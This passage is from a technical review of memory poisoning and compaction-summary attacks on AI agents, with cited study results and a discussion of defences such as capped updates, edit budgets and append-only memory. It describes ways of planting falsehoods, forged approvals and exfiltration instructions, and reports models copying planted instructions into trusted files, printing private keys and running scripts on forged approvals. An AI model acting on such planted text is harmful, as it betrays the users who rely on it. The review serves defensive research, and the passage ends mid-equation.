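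Here $c$ is the classifier's score, $S_t$ is the summary, and $v_{t+1}$ is the next agent's message. If a summary that passes the filter were harmless, the gap would be about zero.

Every summary passed, with an average score of 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. Yet the messages that followed averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the others. A summary might describe a heated discussion with strong disagreement, which contains nothing offensive, but the next agent can tell from it that it is joining a hostile discussion. The summariser was following its prompt, which asked for the tone of the discussion as well as the key points.

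Part of the gap came from the previous message, which the next agent read directly. When Wang and colleagues withheld that message and left only the summary, the gap was 0.097. On their other measure, the average over all later messages, the increase was 0.012. The summary seems to have had its own effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

They then compared filtering before and after summarising. Removing or rewriting hostile messages before summarising reduced the gap from 0.140 to below 0.001, while rewriting the finished summary reduced it only to 0.086. We would expect this because a filter can recognise an insult in the original message, but the summary may no longer contain one.

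The experiment probably overstates the advantage of early cleaning. Cleaning a message before the summary also cleaned the copy that the next agent read directly, so the two filters differed in more than timing. When the software left hostile messages out of the summary but still showed them to the next agent, the gap remained at 0.103, according to the paper's appendix. It is also unclear why rewriting summaries that scored above 0.5 had any effect, since no untreated summary scored that high. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 0.015 to begin with, and the late filter did slightly better than the early one, though the difference was within the margin of error.

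The argument for filtering early still holds for planted falsehoods, though this study did not test them. The best-balanced detector in MPBench missed more of the attacks that lacked recognisable wording, and a summariser can remove such wording when it paraphrases. But a filter that looks for such wording would not have caught the plain sentence about the Corn Hall, before or after summarising.

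### Why Claude Code and Codex were harder to fool

Some agents accept planted text less readily. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied the text files where Claude Code and Codex find their standing instructions and notes about the user's projects. Both agents can edit these files, but the researchers report that untrusted outside content rarely got them to do so.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from an initial exploration, and the paper reports only that such attacks "do not trivially succeed", without giving the number of attempts or a success rate. In all the measured experiments, the hostile text was in the files from the start. The finding is still plausible, and it conflicts less with the other results than it first appears to.

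Instruction files and compaction summaries differ mainly in what triggers the writing. To change an instruction file, an agent has to decide mid-task that the change is worth making and then call an editing tool. The model can decline at that point, and Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the agents treat these files as privileged. Compaction involves no such decision, because the summariser has to process the whole conversation.

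How an agent handles roles also matters. Codex, one of the four agents that keep roles as separate data, resisted in both studies. Claude Code resisted edits to its files, but it was not among the nine agents Dabirsiaghi tested, so that result is not evidence about its compaction.

Agents that save information freely are easier to fool, as HERMES was in MPBench. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested personal agents with access to a user's mailbox and found that hostile emails could enter the agent's memory without the user noticing. This happened at "non-trivial rates" with every model and agent framework tested. Prompt instructions, memory filters and labels on outside content all reduced the rate, but none eliminated it. An assistant that reads email is supposed to remember some of what other people write, so it cannot keep all outside text out of its memory.

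Experiments by Gadgil and colleagues show how planted text can gain authority once it is in an agent's files. How often agents acted on it ranged from never to always, depending on the model and the attacker's goal. In one case, a file of project preferences contained a planted instruction to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. When this was the only attack in the files, GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it did not identify the instruction as malicious either. Without any further action by the attacker, it copied the requirement into a more trusted file, the main instruction file that Codex loads at the start of every session.

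Planted text can also gain credibility from the model's own earlier output. In one case, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to include, in every new Python file, code that prints the user's private key. It complied in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the file from the first session, which already contained the code and made it look like normal practice. The "venue: Lido Rooms" lines in Ines's summary could work in the same way, because the assistant wrote them from the original falsehood and they seem to confirm it.

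### From early attacks to web buttons

An early attack, AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), assumed that the attacker could directly access the agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA (Dong et al., 2025), the attacker only had to send ordinary queries, as any user could, because the agent stored its conversations in a memory shared among all users.

Sunil and colleagues attributed the MINJA attack's high success rates to idealised conditions. In January 2026 they tested it on an agent that answers questions about patient records, trying to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack worked 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine entries already in memory, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

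The agent retrieved the three stored entries most similar to each question, and these were often genuine entries about the patient. When Sunil and colleagues let it retrieve ten entries, the attack's success rates rose back to 38% and 27%. They tested only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The protection also depends on the agent retrieving only a few entries. A model that reads its whole summary on every call will read the false line too, although genuine lines may still help by contradicting it.

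Outside the laboratory, some attackers alter a model's memory without having to persuade the model. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious agent add-ons, distributed through the ClawHub registry, that planted text in agents' memory files. They also describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory, a route that Anthropic has since closed. An installed program can write to a file directly, so a model's caution about untrusted text doesn't protect against it.

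Security companies also publish scenarios that are easy to mistake for incidents. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an undated Forcepoint article by Faizan, describes a travel assistant that remembers a fraudulent booking service from hidden text on a web page. The article explains that another warning sign can be lost when software converts a page to plain text for the model, because the conversion can discard the fact that a human visitor would not have seen part of the page. The accompanying demonstration is a short simulation that uses simple pattern-matching rules instead of a language model, so it illustrates the idea but does not report an attack.

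The clearest evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember something promotional. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law. Free tools for making such buttons were available online.

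Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. Its researchers say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that they could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in Microsoft's Copilot. The method also gets around the protection that worked so well in the coding agents, because the request arrives as the user's own message. Even software that tracks roles perfectly will record it as something the user said.

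## How often does the model act on a false summary?

A false statement can stay in a memory summary for many cycles without affecting what the model does. If Ines asks her assistant to find a piano tuner, it makes no difference whether the summary lists the Corn Hall as open or closed. Even when a planted claim is relevant, the model may ignore it or check it first. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore distinguishes between selecting a stored item for a task and letting it influence the model, and *MemSecBench* traces each false memory to a consequence that researchers can verify outside the model.

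Counting false memories is a poor way to estimate harm and can rank attacks in the wrong order. In Dash and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw, attacks on compaction got into memory 45.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% for text that openly told the agent to remember something. But the agent later followed only 11.3% of the entries planted through compaction, compared with 44.2% of those planted by open instruction. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 5.1% for compaction attacks and 8.1% for open instructions. With HERMES, compaction attacks changed later behaviour in about 60% of attempts.

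### From a written memory to a harmful action

In *Hidden in Memory*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, some of Pulipaka and colleagues' attacks aimed to slant an assistant's answers, for instance towards a brand. Others aimed to make an agent do something harmful, such as sending private data to an outsider. Each of the three main results is a share of something different:

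- GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials. This is a share of all attempts.
- In the tests of harmful actions, the memory system retrieved the false memory for 94–98% of later requests related to the attacker's goal. This is a share of the cases in which the memory was already in the store.
- Agents carried out or attempted the harmful action in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. This is a share of the cases in which the memory was already in the model's context and the request was related to the goal.

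The abstract on the ICML website describes the last figure as a share of successful injections, but according to the paper's definitions and tables, it is a share of successful retrievals.

We can't multiply the 99.8% by the 60–89%, because the first comes from the attacks on answers and the second from the attacks on actions. For harmful actions, GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory 91.5% of the time when it had its own tool for saving memories. The rate fell to 46.5% when a separate model extracted memories from the conversation, which is closer to how a memory summary works. The 99.8% also depends on attack text that an automated procedure had optimised. A simpler text based on earlier work succeeded in only 4.2% of the same trials.

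The paper's appendix reports results for one fixed attack at each of the three stages. The table shows the appendix's rates for harmful actions, converted to counts per 100 attempts. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Assistant wrote the false memory | System then retrieved it for a related request | Agent then acted on it | Agent acted on it, unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
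| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 73 | 63 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 63 | 60 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 81 | 66 | 3 |

For GPT-5.5 and related requests, the calculation is

$$\frac{79}{100} \times \frac{78}{79} \times \frac{65}{78} = \frac{65}{100}$$

The rates can be multiplied because each stage starts with exactly the cases that passed the previous one. Multiplying GPT-5.5's highest writing rate (99.8%) by its retrieval rate (96%) and action rate (79%) from the main tests would have given 76%, which is too high.

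Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall risk of acting on a false memory is much lower than its risk once the memory has reached it. In the main tests, which assume that the memory has reached the model, it acted on the memory in 60% of related requests. It also acted on every false memory that it had written and the system had retrieved, but there were only three. Nearly all of its protection comes from refusing to write the memory, which would not help if a malicious add-on wrote the falsehood straight into a memory file, as in the incidents that Snyk reported.

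The results in the last column would be worse for a memory summary, because the model reads the whole summary whatever the request. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect of putting all stored memories into the model's context instead of retrieving them selectively. Results for related requests stayed roughly the same, but for unrelated requests GPT-5.5 acted on the false memory in 11 of 100 attempts, up from two.

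### Which false memories models use

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background for the task, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The model can then use it and still appear to be doing what the user asked. This may explain why results differed so much between kinds of work. Agents acted on the planted goal in 27 of 30 server administration tests but only 5 of 54 in social media management. A server administrator's agent routinely runs commands and moves files, so one more command or file move may not stand out.

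Instructions to leak data were among the harmful goals least likely to get into memory, but once they were there, every model acted on them more often than on any other category. Models may well be more likely to reject such an instruction in a stranger's document than among the user's own preferences.

When models did not act on a false memory, they usually said nothing about it. GPT-5.4 did not pursue the planted goal in 103 of 200 agent tests, but it explicitly refused in only six of those 103. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 49 of the 134 tests in which it did not pursue the goal. A model that silently ignores the memory avoids harm for the moment, but the user doesn't learn that the memory exists, and the model could still act on it when a later request fits it better.

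Some of the measured effects on answers were also slight. The judging model found at least some influence in 27% of GPT-5.5's answers across related and unrelated requests, and rated it as strong in 18.5%.

In manual tests on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, Pulipaka and colleagues planted the intended false memory in 24 of 25 cases on each site. They drew these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, and they report only whether the assistant stored the memory. The tests therefore confirm that real products can store false memories, but they don't measure how often those products then take harmful actions.

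### Why MemoryDojo found less action

In Yang and colleagues' *MemoryDojo* tests, agents acted on retrieved content at most about a quarter of the time, compared with 60–89% in *Hidden in Memory*. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of later tasks. *MemoryDojo* used ordinary work, while the 60–89% covers only requests chosen to be close to the attacker's goal. Averaged over related and unrelated requests, the rates in *Hidden in Memory* fall to 33–53%.

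The wording of the attack text explains some of the remaining variation. After Yang and colleagues optimised their attack text, agents acted on 29–64% of retrievals, depending on the memory system. With Letta, the share of later sessions that retrieved planted content rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of those sessions in which the agent acted on it rose from 24% to 64%. A test that measured only retrieval would have missed most of this change.

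Retrieving false content often also doesn't mean that the agent will act on it often. When the memory already held dozens of honest conversations, A-MEM returned planted content in 38% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 12% of those. Graphiti returned it in only 5% of sessions, but the agent acted on it in 29% of those. All the tasks affected under Graphiti were of the kind the attacker had targeted, so Graphiti may have returned the content mainly when it was relevant, which is when an agent is most likely to use it.

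None of these rates measures how often users suffer such attacks. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark for memory poisoning, says this of its own success rate, which measures how behaviour changes after the researchers intervene. How common attacks are in deployed systems depends on the memory's design and whether outsiders can reach it.

### False restrictions and false approvals

Dabirsiaghi also tested how agents act on compaction summaries. In one test, the planted text was an instruction to leave a certain directory alone. A fresh agent received the resulting summary and had to plan a task that required editing a file in that directory.

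| Source of the restriction | Plans that avoided the file |
|---|---|
| The user | 98% |
| Planted text | 92% |
| No restriction given | 6% |

With 48 plans in each group, the 6-point gap between the real and planted restrictions could easily be due to chance, but the gap to the third group could not. Some agents listed the files they would normally have edited, and redesigned the work around the restriction. An attacker could plant a restriction to keep an agent that reviews code away from a file with a hidden flaw.

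These agents only stated their plans and did not carry them out. Two of the three summarising prompts came from Codex and Gemini CLI, but Dabirsiaghi tested them on flattened conversations, which neither product uses. The result is good evidence of what models do with a false restriction once it is in the summary, but weaker evidence of how often a real product would put it there.

Acting on a false approval requires more of the agent, because it has to do something risky. Dabirsiaghi planted an approval to download and run a script, then gave the summary to an agent that could run commands in a sealed test environment. The script was harmless. Dabirsiaghi used pi's summarising prompt and put the same approval into histories of four lengths, with five runs per length.

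| Length of history | Summaries that credited the approval to the user | Average prominence of the approval (1–5) | Runs in which the agent ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 tokens | 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
| About 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
| About 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 4.2 | 2 of 5 |
| About 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 3.0 | 2 of 5 |

The agent acted on the approval less often after a long history, even though the approval was in every summary. The drop from five out of five to two out of five is weak evidence by itself, because a gap that large would arise by chance one time in six (Fisher's exact test). With the two shorter histories combined, the agent acted on the approval ten times out of ten, compared with four out of ten for the two longer ones combined. By the same test, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 90.

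Tests with the other four agents that flatten conversations fit the same pattern. OpenHands shortens each message, which reduced its history to about 63,000 tokens, and it ran the script in four of five runs. Opencode, Cline and Aider had histories of between 185,000 and 300,000 tokens, and each ran the script in one of five runs. Dabirsiaghi ensured that the approval reached the summary in all of these runs, so they measure only the last stage, whether the agent acts on the approval.

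### How prominent the claim is

A language model produced the prominence scores in the table by rating how clearly each summary presented the approval, in a separate set of runs at the same lengths. Dabirsiaghi attributes the pattern to the limited space in summaries, which means a longer history has to be compressed more. The approval may be one of the main items in the summary of a short session, but after a long session it is a single line among many project details, and the agent is more likely to investigate before acting.

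To test whether the planted approval's prominence matters, Dabirsiaghi kept the history at about 260,000 tokens and varied only how the approval appeared in it. The summaries with the lowest average score, 2.8, led to no executions in five runs. Two versions tied for the highest score, 4.8, and led to three and four executions. Versions with scores from 3.5 to 4.5 all led to two, so the relationship is visible only at the extremes. The same model wrote the summaries, rated them and acted on them. Prominence may matter, but establishing how much would require a separate judge and more runs.

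In Ines's case, the sentence "deposits under €200 need no confirmation" might appear in a three-line summary or halfway through a two-page one. The assistant reads it either way, but the longer summary also mentions the budget, the choir's earlier payments and the rule about asking first, any of which could prompt the assistant to check.

### Real approvals met the same caution

The drop in action after long histories does not seem to come from agents noticing the forgery, because Dabirsiaghi found the same drop when the user had really given the approval. After about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the script in all five runs with the real approval and all five with the planted one. After about 263,000 tokens, it ran the script in two of five runs with each. It never ran the script without either approval.

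If the agent had been detecting forgeries, it should have followed real approvals more often than planted ones. Five runs per group are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, but one seems unlikely because once the summary credits the planted approval to the user, the agent has little or nothing to distinguish it from a real one. The larger test with restrictions also found similar results for real and planted text.

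An assistant that hesitates over a planted permission to pay a deposit will hesitate just as much over one that Ines actually gave. Making the assistant more careful would therefore reduce the harm from false approvals, but it would also make it question genuine ones more often.

### Whether the agent's earlier doubts survive

In the staged tests, a fresh agent receives a summary without having seen the planted text, whereas an agent in a real session reads that text before compaction and may object to it. Dabirsiaghi therefore ran six pairs of sessions in the actual pi program with GPT-5.6-Luna. The sessions in each pair differed only by one forged line in a setup guide. An attack counted as successful only if the agent refused to run the script before compaction and ran it afterwards.

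This happened in three of the six sessions with the forged line and in none of the five usable clean sessions. The sixth clean session was unusable because the agent ran the script before compaction, so there was no earlier refusal for the summary to omit. If the forged line had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The staged tests make the live result more convincing, because agents in those tests also ran the script only with an approval.

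The result also depends on what the user said after compaction. In these sessions, the user asked neutrally what came next. In three other sessions, the user only acknowledged the last message, and the agent never ran the script, although two of the summaries contained the false approval. When the user pressed to get the work finished, agents ran the script both with and without the false approval in the summary. The rate of "about half" was therefore measured with one kind of follow-up message in one product.

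The agent's own earlier refusal was the most common reason the attack failed. In roughly half the sessions, the summary kept that refusal as an instruction for later work. In the others, compaction removed or overrode it, as in the session described earlier.

Dabirsiaghi then directly tested the effect of an earlier check. Each history was about 112,000 tokens long and included a genuine inspection in which the agent read the script, listed specific problems and declined to run it. Across two models and five versions of the surrounding text, the agent later executed the script in one of 50 runs. Ten of those runs contained no planted text, so one in 40 is the fairer figure. In the previous test, which used histories of about the same length without the check, the agent executed the script in two of five runs.

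The check did not keep the false approval out of memory. In the version with only a forged approval, nine of ten summaries still attributed the approval to the user. But the summaries also recorded the agent's objections, and some included the point that the user's permission did not remove the security problem. In the single run where the agent went ahead, the summary contained both the approval and the concerns and left open whether to go ahead.

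The scripted inspection was more thorough than many real ones, so the rate in ordinary use is probably higher than one in 40. The experiment still suggests that agents should write down why they decline something, so that the summariser can preserve the reason. Most models in *Hidden in Memory* silently ignored the suspicious instruction, which left no evidence against it in the history.

These rates also depend on the script being harmless. When Dabirsiaghi tried a script that would have stolen passwords or keys, no agent ran it, even when the summary contained the false approval. One agent refused but stated that the user had approved the command earlier. It had accepted the false memory, so the approval could still influence its response to a later request that looked less dangerous.

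## How much does limiting each update limit the damage?

Even if a summariser sometimes accepts a planted falsehood, the system around it can use a bounded update, a rule that limits how much one cycle changes the memory. When the memory consists of numbers, this limit sets an exact maximum for the damage per cycle. It does not set one for text, and the rules that developers use instead protect against other problems more than against planted falsehoods.

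### A memory that is one number

Suppose Ines's assistant keeps an estimate for each hall of the share of bookings that the hall cancels. Call the estimate $m$ and the latest report $x$. An ordinary rule moves $m$ a fixed fraction $a$ of the way towards $x$. The bounded version limits the size of that move to $D$:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \text{clip}\big(a(x_t - m_t),\, -D,\, +D\big)$$

The clip function leaves any value between $-D$ and $+D$ alone and replaces anything outside that range with the nearer limit. Since no single step is larger than $D$, the distance covered in $k$ steps is at most their sum:

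$$|m_{t+k} - m_t| \le \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} |m_{t+i+1} - m_{t+i}| \le kD$$

So $k$ false cycles move the memory by at most $kD$, however extreme the false reports are. The gap between this memory and a clean arm's can reach $2kD$, because honest reports might have moved the clean arm's memory by $kD$ in the opposite direction over the same cycles.

In this invented example, the hall really cancels 20% of bookings, every honest report is 0.2, and an attacker sends three reports of 1. The rule uses $a = 0.5$ and $D = 0.05$.

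| Cycle | Report | Estimate with cap | Estimate without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 (false) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 (false) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 (false) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.2875 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.2125 | 0.244 |

The cap reduces the peak error from 0.70 to 0.15. The capped estimate is also closer to the truth after four clean cycles, but only because its error was smaller when those cycles began. From the same starting error, the cap slows recovery or leaves it unchanged. A memory that is off by $d$ needs at least $(d - \varepsilon)/D$ clean cycles to come within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If a malicious add-on wrote 0.9 into the store, bypassing the update rule, the capped memory would take 13 clean cycles to come within 0.05 of the true value, while the uncapped one would take four.

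### What stops a patient attacker

The bound $kD$ grows with every false cycle. With 14 false reports in a row instead of three, the attacker gets the capped estimate to 0.90 as well.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed this kind of limit for a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector stores the average of past traffic and accepts new data only within a radius $r$ of that average. With a memory of fixed size $n$, each accepted point can move the average by at most $r/n$. An attacker who knows the detector's state places every point at the edge of the accepted region. After $i$ such points, the average has moved by $i/n$ radii, and it keeps moving at the same rate as the attacker adds more.

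They compare this with a detector that averages everything it has seen, so that each new point counts for less than the one before. The attacker then needs at least $n(e^{d} - 1)$ points to move the average by $d$ radii. For $n = 100$ and a shift of three radii, the attacker needs about 1,900 points instead of 300. But legitimate new data also counts for less and less, so the detector can no longer follow real changes in the traffic.

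A limit on the attacker's share of the input works better. If the attacker supplies a fraction $\nu$ of the points and the rest are honest, the expected shift never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, no matter how long the attack lasts. That is 0.11 for an attacker with 10% of the input and 1 for an attacker with half. The result assumes that honest points centre on the original average and that the detector goes on accepting all of them.

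The same thing happens in the choir example. If false and honest reports alternate, each honest report undoes enough of the previous false one to keep the capped estimate below 0.30, while the uncapped estimate climbs to about 0.73. With two false reports for every honest one, the capped estimate gains 0.05 every three cycles until it is close to the attacker's value. A cap therefore protects the memory as long as honest input arrives often enough to pull it back. An attacker gets one cycle from a shared web page that an assistant reads once, but many more from a package whose documentation a coding agent opens in every session.

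### A simulation with capped changes

*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) tested limits on the size of each change in a simulated care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Every seven days, a small language model, Llama 3 8B, assessed the loneliest residents. Fixed formulas then used its assessments to adjust three settings, such as the probability of a home visit, by at most 0.05 each at a time. In another version, the language model chose the new settings itself, from anywhere in the permitted range.

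On a scale from 0 to 1, average final loneliness was 0.607 with the capped formulas, 0.687 with the unconstrained model, and 0.674 with settings that never changed, so letting the model adjust the settings freely brought no benefit. Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the capped formulas and the unconstrained model to the cap, because the unconstrained model's settings went back and forth while the capped ones moved steadily in one direction.

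The paper's own sensitivity test doesn't support giving the cap much credit for limiting the damage, since caps of 0.03 and 0.08 produced exactly the same loneliness as 0.05. The cap also wasn't the only difference between the two versions, because only one followed explicit rules. The one setting whose formula contains an adjustable cap, the intensity of social events, never changed in any run, so that cap probably never took effect.

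The experiment tested stability without feeding the system false information, and it capped changes to policy settings rather than to a memory of past events. It is weak evidence that small steps can keep a system steady, and it doesn't show how well a cap works against someone trying to move the system.

### One word can reverse a meaning

The proof for numbers works because the distance between two values of $m$ is also the size of the error. A cap on a memory summary would need a measure of distance $d$ between texts with a similar property. If $b(S)$ is the probability that the assistant books the Lido Rooms after reading summary $S$, the property is

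$$|b(S) - b(S')| \le L \cdot d(S, S')$$

for some reasonably small $L$. Then $k$ capped updates could change the assistant's behaviour by at most $kLD$. Counting changed words doesn't have this property. "Corn Hall open in May" and "Corn Hall shut in May" differ by one word and lead to different bookings.

Many systems measure distance with embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the model treats the texts as nearly equivalent. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a component in a working agent system that used this measure to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The component was supposed to raise an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60.

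Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning, and it flagged none. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, still too high to trigger the alarm. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the component's balanced accuracy was at most 58%, where guessing gives 50%. It did worst on changes of quantity, such as a change to Ines's budget, and on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should", such as a change to the rule about asking before any payment.

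A limit on how much of the wording an update can change would let through reversed instructions and block faithful restatements. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's test texts, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%.

These results come from small sets of texts and a single deployed system. Some stronger embedding models could tell reversals from paraphrases when both had the same number of words in common with the original. But when Frias used the best of these models in the same check on separately written texts, it did no better than guessing.

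Attackers can also falsify a memory while changing little of its text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), a study of agents that remember images as well as text, compared stored entries before and after an attack. Each falsified entry kept most of its original wording, with one false claim inserted, so comparing the two versions would hardly have revealed the change.

### Limits on length

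A length limit is the simplest limit to enforce on a text. It prevents a planted document from filling the memory, but a falsehood can be short, and a full memory must drop something to make room for it. Dash and colleagues gave HERMES's small memory as one reason it was easier to poison than OpenClaw.

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested how false input affects a memory with a length limit. Claude Opus 5.5 received ten simulated days of conversation and updated a list of notes each night. It could add, change or merge notes, but the list had to stay below a limit that rose from 19,500 to 117,000 tokens. Before each update, Zou corrupted a share of the day's messages. One kind of corruption replaced details with plausible but false ones or swapped in messages from earlier days. The other inserted passages and words from *Moby-Dick*.

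| Share of messages corrupted | Questions answered correctly, wrong details | Questions answered correctly, *Moby-Dick* text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Scores varied by about five points between conversation histories, so only the drop to 60% is clearly more than chance. At 40% corruption, the memory from one run with *Moby-Dick* text contained no text from the novel and 112 notes marking content as corrupted. The memory from a run with wrong details contained one such note. The model stored the wrong details as fact, often when another message still gave the right answer. When wrong details corrupted some but not all of the messages relevant to a question, the model answered correctly 40% of the time, compared with 75% in the clean runs.

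The length limit did not prevent this. When the memory was too long, the software removed details from whichever notes the model had rated least important, and it never had to delete a whole note. A planted claim that the model rates as important would therefore outlast true but minor details. Zou's corruptions were also scattered at random, whereas an attacker would pick one falsehood and might repeat it.

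### Limits on the number of edits

Another approach prevents one kind of failure by letting the model make only separate changes instead of rewriting the whole text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its accumulated notes in full after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The paper's own system, ACE, keeps the notes as numbered items. The model proposes new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so one bad cycle can't wipe out the rest of the notes.

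In a poisoned memory, that means the accurate line about the Corn Hall's price and capacity is more likely to survive, but the false line about repairs is protected just as much.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a numerical cap. The system improves a "skill", a document of instructions that an agent reads before a task. A second model proposes additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them by expected usefulness, and applies only the top few. The limit starts at four edits per step and falls to two.

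| Benchmark | With edit budget | Without edit budget |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (question answering) | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 61.3 | 57.3 |

The budget helped slightly on all three. In another comparison in the same paper, however, what appears to be the same four-edit setting scored 56.5 on the mathematics benchmark, lower than the version with no budget. A budget of 16 edits did about as well as one of four. The differences between runs seem to be as large as the budget's effect.

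*SkillOpt* tests every revised document on a separate set of tasks and keeps the revision only if the score improves, a safeguard most memory summaries lack. A false instruction that hurt performance on those tasks would fail this check, with or without an edit budget. An assistant's memory of Ines's concert has no such test set, and a false line about one hall wouldn't lower a general score. Yang and colleagues did not test their system under attack.

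How a system counts edits also determines what the budget can prevent. *DUET* (2026), which trains pairs of agents by revising their instructions, uses a similar budget and counts each unbroken block of changed text as one edit. Changing "open" to "shut" and inserting a paragraph of any length each count as one edit. The first update is exempt so that the system can write a complete document from nothing. If a later revision exceeds the budget, the model gets one more attempt to shorten it, and the revision can go ahead even if it is still over budget. These choices are sensible for improving instructions, but in a memory under attack they would leave the first update unlimited and allow later ones to exceed the limit.

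### Adding without rewriting

A stricter rule lets the model append new entries but not change existing ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ACE, measured how this rule affects ordinary accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4 a long series of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and had it write lessons from its experience after every step. They compared accuracy after 400 steps under different restrictions on what each update could read or change.

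| How the memory changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrote existing entries in place | 43.2% |
| It could only append, and saw the existing entries while writing | 50.0% |
| It could append and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| It could only append, and did not see the existing entries | 70.0% |
| The system kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

All the input was clean, so the updating itself caused the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but in their table, forbidding it gained only about seven points. Hiding the earlier entries from the model as well gained another 20, so earlier lessons seem to have distorted the new ones. Allowing deletion also helped, which suggests that a memory that can only grow accumulates harmful entries.

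A simpler experiment isolates the effect of repeated updates. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. It then updated its memory repeatedly as it went through the same 19 puzzles, with the correct solutions supplied. By the tenth round, it solved only about half of them. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the main text gives 54% as the share it solved.) When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in a single update, accuracy stayed at 100%. In ten repeat runs on a set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

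Zhang's web article *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* describes a lesson about a puzzle in which the solver had to recolour the largest object. The first version of the lesson referred to maximum size. After 50 rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, the lesson was to find the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute. The word "size" could be lost without a large change in any single rewrite, so a cap on each one might not have prevented this.

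Append-only memory probably has mixed results against planted falsehoods. It preserves the genuine entry that a rewrite might have replaced, so the model can at least notice a contradiction. Hiding old entries from the model while it writes should also make it harder for a planted line to spread into new ones, as happened in *MemoryDojo*. But the planted line stays in memory. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, the attacks that added entries left existing ones untouched, and every planted entry survived in every memory system tested.

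Raw records also preserve the source of a claim and any doubt about it, which a summariser may remove. However, they contain the attacker's text in full, and Memora, which keeps complete session records, was still among the most affected systems in *MemoryDojo*. Raw records also soon outgrow the context window.

### Training the summariser to react less

The rules so far restrict what a model may do to its memory. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model that writes the memory. In its agents, a small language model rewrites a short memory after every action, and the paper studies which extra training goals make that memory more useful. One of these goals, Update Stability, trains the model to react less to errors in the memory it receives.

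During training, they take a correct incoming memory $p$ and make an altered copy $\tilde p$ by deleting a sentence, replacing an object or place, or inserting a statement. The model processes both versions with everything else held fixed. The sensitivity ratio compares the change that comes out with the change that went in:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert q - \tilde q \rVert}{\lVert \phi(p) - \phi(\tilde p) \rVert + \delta}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \max(0,\ \rho - 1)^2$$

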